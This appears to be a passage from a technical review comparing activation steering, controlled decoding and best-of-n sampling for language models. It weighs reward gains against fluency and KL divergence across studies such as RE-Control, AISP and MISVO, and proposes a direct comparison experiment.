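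They used sequential Monte Carlo with short programs in place of a value function. A quick check at each token looks for signs of the construction, such as the word "enjoy", and a stricter one examines the finished sentence. They compared the results with an earlier study by Dominik Glandorf and colleagues, which used FUDGE to control each token and also tried fine-tuning. GPT-4o rated the quality of the answers. Each cell shows the value without the method and then with it. The two studies had different baselines, so quality can be compared only within a row or between the first two rows.

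| Method | Constructions present (%) | Appropriateness | Richness of content | Grammatical correctness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenwise control (FUDGE) | 53.8 / 69.1 | 4.45 / 4.31 | 4.35 / 4.27 | 2.90 / 2.80 | 4.92 / 4.87 |
| Fine-tuning | 53.8 / 56.2 | 4.45 / 4.09 | 4.35 / 3.98 | 2.90 / 2.29 | 4.92 / 4.70 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 32 texts | 49.2 / 78.1 | 4.12 / 3.94 | 3.11 / 3.03 | 4.56 / 4.50 | 4.20 / 4.02 |

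Tokenwise control added 15 percentage points of coverage and lowered each rating by 0.14 or less. Fine-tuning added far less coverage and lowered the ratings more. Sequential Monte Carlo added 29 points and lowered each rating by 0.18 or less. This is good evidence that controlled decoding can have a large effect with little loss of quality, although a fluent sentence can easily include a required grammatical construction.

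A stricter test with smaller models also limited them to about 3,400 words that an elementary learner would know. Quality improved as the number of partial texts rose, especially under the vocabulary limit. We'd expect this if a hard filter can leave a single text with only awkward continuations, while parallel texts give the decoder alternatives. Using more texts slows generation, though, and with 32 the Llama model wrote only 60 words per minute, which is slower than many learners read.

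Strong control can still ruin text. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) tested guidance in masked diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. Guidance compares the model's predictions with and without a condition, such as positive sentiment, and exaggerates the difference. On all seven tasks, perplexity under GPT-2 was lowest at a weak guidance setting of 0.5 and 3.6 to 11.2 times as high at a setting of 4. These models don't write from left to right, so the numbers may not carry over to token-by-token decoding, but the pattern resembles the one for activation edits.

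The collapse was much worse in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026), which mixes an n-gram model of an author's style into the logits. An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it. With a style model built from *Don Quixote*, perplexity under the base model improved from 43 to 21 at a mixing weight of 0.1, but exceeded 1,500 at 0.8. With a style model built from scientific papers, perplexity was above 6,000 at every weight from 0.15 up.

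An n-gram model captures which words tend to follow each other in a style, but not whether the finished text will make sense. It can also favour one word over another by a factor of thousands because one pair of words appears in its source and the other doesn't. A value function for a reward between 0 and 1, at a strength of 2.2, can't favour one word over another by a factor of more than 9.

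## Which does better when the two are compared directly?

In the few direct comparisons, text from edited activations usually scored at least as high on reward as text from best-of-n, and seemed about as fluent. But researchers optimised these edits against a reward, often for one prompt at a time, and mostly applied them only to the last activation before the logits, so they differ from ordinary steering vectors. No one seems to have compared fixed steering vectors with resampling at equal effect while judging fluency separately.

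### Edits guided by a value function

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, proposed RE-Control, which computes a new edit at every token. They drew several answers per prompt from the unmodified model, scored the finished answers, and trained a small network $V$ to predict the score from the model's last activation at any point in the text. This is a value function like those in controlled decoding, except that its input is an activation. During generation, the edit $u$ starts at zero and moves in the direction that raises the predicted reward fastest:

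$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha\, \nabla V(h + u)$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $\alpha$ is the step size. Kong and colleagues protected the text's fluency by limiting the size and number of steps.

An edit at this point goes straight into the logits. No later layer processes it, and it leaves no trace in the attention cache. If $w_i$ is the column of the final matrix for token $i$, the edited probability is

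$$q_i \propto p_i\, e^{w_i \cdot u}$$

This has the same form as controlled decoding, which multiplies each base probability by a factor. So RE-Control is closer to controlled decoding than to a steering vector added at a middle layer. The same is true of most of the edits in this section.

Kong and colleagues tested it on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. "Diversity" in their table is the product of the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences in an answer. "Coherence" is the similarity between numerical summaries of the prompt and the answer. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the answer to a reference answer from the dataset. The fixed edit adds the same vector at every token, and controlled decoding is Mudgal and colleagues' method.

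| Model | Method | Diversity | Coherence | Reward | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7 billion | None | 0.816 | 0.568 | 5.894 | 57.6 |
| | Prompt | 0.817 | 0.570 | 5.913 | 66.0 |
| | Fixed edit | 0.818 | 0.568 | 5.907 | 64.3 |
| | Controlled decoding | 0.805 | 0.576 | 6.105 | 74.6 |
| | RE-Control | 0.824 | 0.579 | 6.214 | 75.6 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | None | 0.705 | 0.613 | 3.439 | 42.3 |
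| | Prompt | 0.746 | 0.620 | 4.010 | 52.3 |
| | Fixed edit | 0.698 | 0.610 | 3.449 | 52.6 |
| | Controlled decoding | 0.648 | 0.575 | 4.397 | 49.6 |
| | RE-Control | 0.699 | 0.615 | 3.512 | 58.0 |

On Falcon, controlled decoding lowered diversity and coherence, while RE-Control, which edits activations, unexpectedly left them almost unchanged. However, controlled decoding raised the reward by 0.96 and RE-Control by only 0.07, so the edit may have preserved the text because it had less effect. On Vicuna, where the reward gains were more similar, the two methods were within 0.02 of each other on both diversity and coherence.

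Neither measure tests fluency well. The broken restaurant review, "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##", repeats no pair of adjacent words, so it gets the highest possible diversity score, 1. It also mentions food and service, so its coherence score might be fairly high.

Kong and colleagues chose RE-Control's step size and number of steps to maximize the sum of reward, diversity and coherence, so they had excluded settings that visibly damaged the text. At some stronger settings, diversity and coherence fell almost to zero. Kong and colleagues didn't compare RE-Control with best-of-n.

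Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026) compared the two directly in *Pref-CTRL*. They trained a value function partly on pairs of answers that people had ranked, so that it would score the preferred answer higher. In their tests on HH-RLHF with Hermes 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, they also included CAST, which applies a steering vector only to prompts that meet a condition. Three language models judged how often each method's answer was better than the reference.

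| Method | Llama judge (%) | DeepSeek judge (%) | GPT judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 85.3 | 78.9 | 72.1 |
| CAST | 86.0 | 79.9 | 74.7 |
| Pref-CTRL | 85.7 | 84.3 | 73.6 |

With 1,000 test prompts, only Pref-CTRL's lead with the DeepSeek judge is clearly too large to be due to chance. CAST, the method most like an ordinary steering vector in these comparisons, did about as well as best-of-n. But a preference for one answer over another reflects helpfulness and harmlessness as well as fluency, and a model can do well on harmful requests just by declining them politely.

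### Searching for an edit by trial and error

*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* argues that choosing among drafts works badly when the base model is weak or the drafts are few, and adjusts answers in a continuous space instead. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, had a similar motive for their method, AISP, which needs no value function. For each prompt, it works as follows:

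1. Generate 32 answers, adding different random noise to the last activation at every token.
2. Score the answers, and give high-scoring ones more weight, much as soft best-of-n does.
3. Take the weighted average of the noise at each position, and centre the next round of noise there.
4. After 32 rounds, return the best of all 1,024 answers.

AISP is equivalent to best-of-32 with noisy drafts when it runs for a single round and puts all the weight on the top answer. Kanai and colleagues tested best-of-1,024 with noise centred on zero, and it did about as well as ordinary best-of-1,024, with similar diversity and coherence. Random noise of that size evidently did little harm when added to the last activation.

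The tests covered three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two reward models, on HH-RLHF and SHP, a set of questions and answers from Reddit. AISP had a higher average reward than ordinary best-of-n with 1,024 drafts in all 12 combinations, and its coherence score stayed within 0.03 of best-of-n's. GPT-4 preferred AISP's answers in 9 combinations and best-of-n's in 1, though often by small margins, and the two tied in the other 2. With half as many drafts, AISP had the higher reward in only 7 combinations, because its early rounds use drafts inefficiently.

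Programming problems give better evidence that the edited answers were sound, because broken code fails the tests. With Llama 3, AISP solved 41.4% of the problems in the HumanEval benchmark and best-of-n solved 34.1%. Both methods chose their answers with a reward model, not with the tests used for the final score.

Last-layer methods sometimes failed badly in the same study. RE-Control's diversity fell below 0.35 in 4 of the 12 combinations, all four on HH-RLHF. In the worst one, with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, diversity was 0.00003 and coherence 0.025, so the answers must have been almost pure repetition. ARGS, a form of controlled decoding that adds a reward to each candidate token's logit, had the same coherence in that combination but a diversity of 0.93, which suggests its answers were nonsensical but not repetitive. Kanai and colleagues explain that ARGS needs a reward model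 that can score unfinished text, and theirs could score only complete answers.

These failures are evidence against a simple ranking of the two approaches. Controlled decoding with an unsuitable reward ruined the text as badly as a bad edit did, while best-of-n with the same reward models kept its usual diversity and coherence. The reward comparison is less fair to RE-Control because it writes one answer per prompt, while AISP and best-of-n choose from 1,024.

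Kanai and colleagues also measured KL divergence from the base model on the edited model's own outputs, for 100 prompts and answers of at most 128 tokens. A setting that put nearly all the weight on the top answers gave a divergence of 141 nats and a reward of −2.15, while one that spread the weight more evenly gave 19 nats and −2.12. The extra divergence of around 120 nats therefore didn't raise the reward. Best-of-1,024 sampling can't diverge from the base model by more than 5.9 nats.

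### What a steered model can't do

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most informative comparison in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. They ask how close an edited model can get to the tilted distribution, which gives the most reward for a given divergence. They edit the model by adding a vector $u_t$ to the last activation at each position in the answer. These vectors can produce only a restricted family of distributions, which generally doesn't include the tilted distribution.

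One reason is that $u_t$ is the same whatever the model has written so far. Suppose a model writes two-word reviews, "very good", "very bad", "not good" and "not bad", each 25% of the time, and we count "very good" and "not bad" as positive. To get 90% positive reviews, the tilted distribution gives each of those two a 45% probability. This makes "good" more likely after "very" and "bad" more likely after "not". A single vector for the second word can't do both, because it changes the odds of "good" against "bad" by the same factor after either first word.

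The steered model can still reach 90%, but only by concentrating on one of the positive reviews. The least divergent way is to write "very good" 89.7% of the time and "not bad" 0.3%, or the reverse. The divergence is then 0.97 nats, compared with 0.37 for the tilted distribution. The text is fluent in both cases, so the extra divergence here reflects lost variety, not lost fluency.

The family is also restricted because an activation has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. No vector can set every logit independently, so raising some tokens' logits will raise or lower others.

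### How the Fisher penalty works

Entesari and colleagues call their method MISVO. It looks for the vectors that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{c}{2} \sum_t u_t^\top \bar{F}_t\, u_t$$

where $R$ is the reward, $c$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\bar F_t$ is the average Fisher matrix at position $t$ (the measure of sensitivity that FishBack also uses). The quantity $\frac12 u_t^\top \bar F_t u_t$ approximates the KL divergence that the edit causes at that token. A penalty on the length of $u_t$ would discourage all directions equally, but this one discourages mainly those that change the probabilities.

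In each round, MISVO draws $K$ answers from the steered model and scores them. If an answer scores above the average of the others, MISVO changes each $u_t$ to make that answer's token at position $t$ more likely. If it scores below that average, MISVO makes those tokens less likely. MISVO then subtracts the gradient of the penalty, $c\bar F_t u_t$. After $N$ rounds, it returns the best answer from any round.

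The penalty is only an approximation. MISVO estimates the Fisher matrices once, from the first round of unedited answers, and doesn't update them as the edits grow. It also ignores how changing one word affects the divergence at later words, which is part of how damage builds up over a text. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for a fixed length, the error in the penalty's gradient shrinks with the square of the edits' size. This gives some assurance for small edits but little for large ones.

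More accurate versions didn't help in practice. Recomputing the matrices from the steered model's own text gave a reward of 8.92, compared with 9.26 for the frozen version. The test used only one random seed, so the difference may not mean much.

### MISVO against best-of-n

Entesari and colleagues gave MISVO, AISP and best-of-n the same number of drafts per prompt. A small reward model scored the answers to 500 SHP prompts. For 120 programming problems, the reward was the share of tests passed. In the table, AISP's programming scores are the better of two settings.

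| Task | Model | Drafts | Best-of-n | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (reward) | LFM2.5, 1.2 billion | 256 | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| | Gemma 3, 4 billion | 256 | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| | Llama 3, 8 billion | 1,024 | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| | Phi-4, 14 billion | 1,024 | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| Programming (% of tests) | LFM2.5 | 256 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 73.9 |
| | Gemma 3 | 256 | 73.9 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
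| | Llama 3 | 1,024 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 73.3 |

MISVO beat best-of-n in six of the seven comparisons and tied in the other. On SHP, its answers were slightly less repetitive (diversity was 0.01 to 0.03 higher), and their coherence was within 0.02 of best-of-n's. On the programming problems, its diversity was the same or up to 0.03 lower.

With the same number of drafts, MISVO took about twice as long per prompt as best-of-256 on one GPU in the two models where Entesari and colleagues timed it, and used about three times as much memory. Best-of-n could have drawn about 512 answers in that time. If rewards are normally distributed, the extra answers would raise the best answer's reward by around 0.2 standard deviations on average, which would narrow the gap but might not close it.

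The SHP results may also reflect over-optimisation, because the same reward model guided the search and supplied the final score. Some of MISVO's lead may come from finding that model's mistakes more efficiently. The programming results are harder to inflate this way, although the methods also had access to the test results during the search.

### Ten times the divergence

Entesari and colleagues ran a smaller test with LFM2.5 on 100 SHP prompts to find out how far the edits moved the model. They included MISVO without its penalty and with two other penalties. The length in the table is the length of all the steering vectors for an answer, joined end to end. The figure for best-of-256 is the theoretical limit on its divergence.

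| Method | Reward | Length of edit | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | none | at most 4.55 |
| Penalty on KL divergence | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |

The Fisher penalty cut the divergence by 71% with no loss of reward, both by shortening the edit and by pointing it in a less sensitive direction. The edit without a penalty was 1.4 times as long as MISVO's. If both edits pointed in equally sensitive directions, the extra length would about double the divergence, but the divergence was 3.4 times as high. Penalising the KL divergence itself did worse on both divergence and reward, perhaps because random samples give a very noisy estimate of its gradient.

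Every edit that earned more reward than best-of-256 had a divergence at least ten times best-of-256's limit. The only edit below that limit earned less reward than best-of-256. Some of the extra divergence is unavoidable, because best-of-n is already close to the best trade-off between reward and divergence, so a method that earns much more reward has to diverge more. The reward differences are uncertain, because there were only 100 prompts and rewards varied by about 3 points from prompt to prompt.

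The divergences for the edits aren't quite the same quantity as the limit for best-of-n. By the chain rule, the divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token, measured on text from the edited model. Entesari and colleagues used text from the unedited model instead. The true figure could be lower, because vectors tuned to one kind of answer may clash with the words of another. It could also be higher, because edited text may lead to contexts where the edits have more effect.

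The divergences also describe the steered model after the last round, while the answers scored for diversity and coherence could come from any round. More importantly, each of those answers was the best of 256. Even if half of the edited drafts had been broken, about 128 readable ones would have been left to choose from. The average reward of AISP's drafts fell in its later rounds in LFM2.5, which Entesari and colleagues consider consistent with excessive steering, but that drop couldn't lower the reward of the best answer already found. The good scores therefore show that editing followed by selection gives good answers, but not how fluent a typical edited answer was.

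### Divergence isn't damage

On LFM2.5, AISP's KL divergence from the base model was about six times MISVO's, yet the two methods' diversity and coherence scores on SHP differed by less than 0.01. Those scores are crude measures of the selected answers, but there is also a general reason why KL divergence is a poor measure of lost fluency.

Divide all possible texts into broken ones, $B$, and coherent ones, $C$. Let $b_0$ be the share of broken texts under the base distribution $p$, and $b$ the share under a changed distribution $q$. The divergence then splits into three parts:

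$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \left[ b \ln \frac{b}{b_0} + (1-b) \ln \frac{1-b}{1-b_0} \right] + b\, D_{\text{KL}}(q_B \,\|\, p_B) + (1-b)\, D_{\text{KL}}(q_C \,\|\, p_C)$$

where $q_B$ is $q$ restricted to broken texts, and so on. Only the part in square brackets depends on how common broken text has become. The last part measures how much the method changes which coherent texts the model writes, and it can be very large without any damage.

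A model that writes only gibberish can have a lower divergence from the base model than one that writes fluently about wine. The base model in the wine example mentions the wine in all 20 sentences of only one review in $10^{20}$. If a prompt made it do so every time, the divergence would be at least 46 nats, about the same as MISVO's, and every review could still be well written. In an earlier example, 0.88 nats was enough to raise the share of broken outputs from 0.1% to 20%, and at 6.9 nats every output could be broken.

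Prompts are a useful comparison because they also change activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) expresses a prompt's effect as an activation edit, the difference between an answer's activations with and without the prompt. This edit varies across tokens and layers, and it can change the output greatly. But the model can usually continue fluently because the resulting activations are ones it computes from ordinary text.

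If the base model is fluent, a small density ratio is therefore enough to guarantee fluent outputs, but outputs can also be fluent without one. Once some texts become $10^{20}$ times as likely, the ratio no longer guarantees anything, and only reading or testing the outputs can show whether they are good.

### The missing experiment

*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) comes closest to a proper test. It used gradients to edit activations during generation, and compared the results with reranked samples from the unedited model, as in best-of-n. The edits greatly improved how well the text fitted the topic, and reranking mostly helped too. People's fluency ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, were distributed very similarly for both methods. This is some evidence against the claim that edits damage fluency more than resampling does. But the edits weren't fixed steering vectors, and the comparison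 didn't match the two methods on how strongly they affected the topic.

*Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) offers a better design. It compares best-of-n with a method that changes the order in which a masked diffusion model fixes its tokens, using about the same number of generations for each. The researchers recommend comparing whole curves of target score against perplexity instead of isolated points. Their comparison with best-of-n does not include activation steering, but the same design would suit it.

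A direct test would take one open model and compare a fixed steering vector in the middle layers with best-of-n and controlled decoding. Researchers would tune each method until the same share of outputs showed the behaviour, say 70%, 90% and 99%, measured with a classifier that no method had used as a reward. For a behaviour that half of the base outputs show, picking from 3 drafts gives 87.5% and picking from 4 gives 93.8%. Using 4 drafts for two prompts in five and 3 for the rest gives 90%. The test would also need to include rarer behaviours, because those are the main reason to prefer editing activations.

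People who didn't know which method produced each text would then rate its fluency separately from how well it showed the behaviour. The study should report the share of broken texts as well as the average rating. If 0.1% of resampled texts and 1.6% of edited texts were broken, 1,000 texts from each method would include about 1 broken resampled text and 16 broken edited texts, a clear difference. With 100 from each, there would be a 20% chance of seeing no broken edited texts. Testing several lengths would show whether the gap grows as texts get longer.

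Testing the edited model both with a single draft and with best-of-n would separate the effect of the edit from that of selection. Editing the last activation would also be a useful test. If this caused the same divergence and behaviour as the middle-layer vector but less damage, that would be evidence that the later layers' processing of the edit causes harm beyond the change in probabilities.

Rejection sampling requires modest compute for a small model. Collecting 1,000 examples of a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 reviews takes about a million drafts, or 300 million tokens if each draft is 300 tokens long. That would take about 15 hours at the speed Entesari and colleagues measured for LFM2.5 on one GPU.
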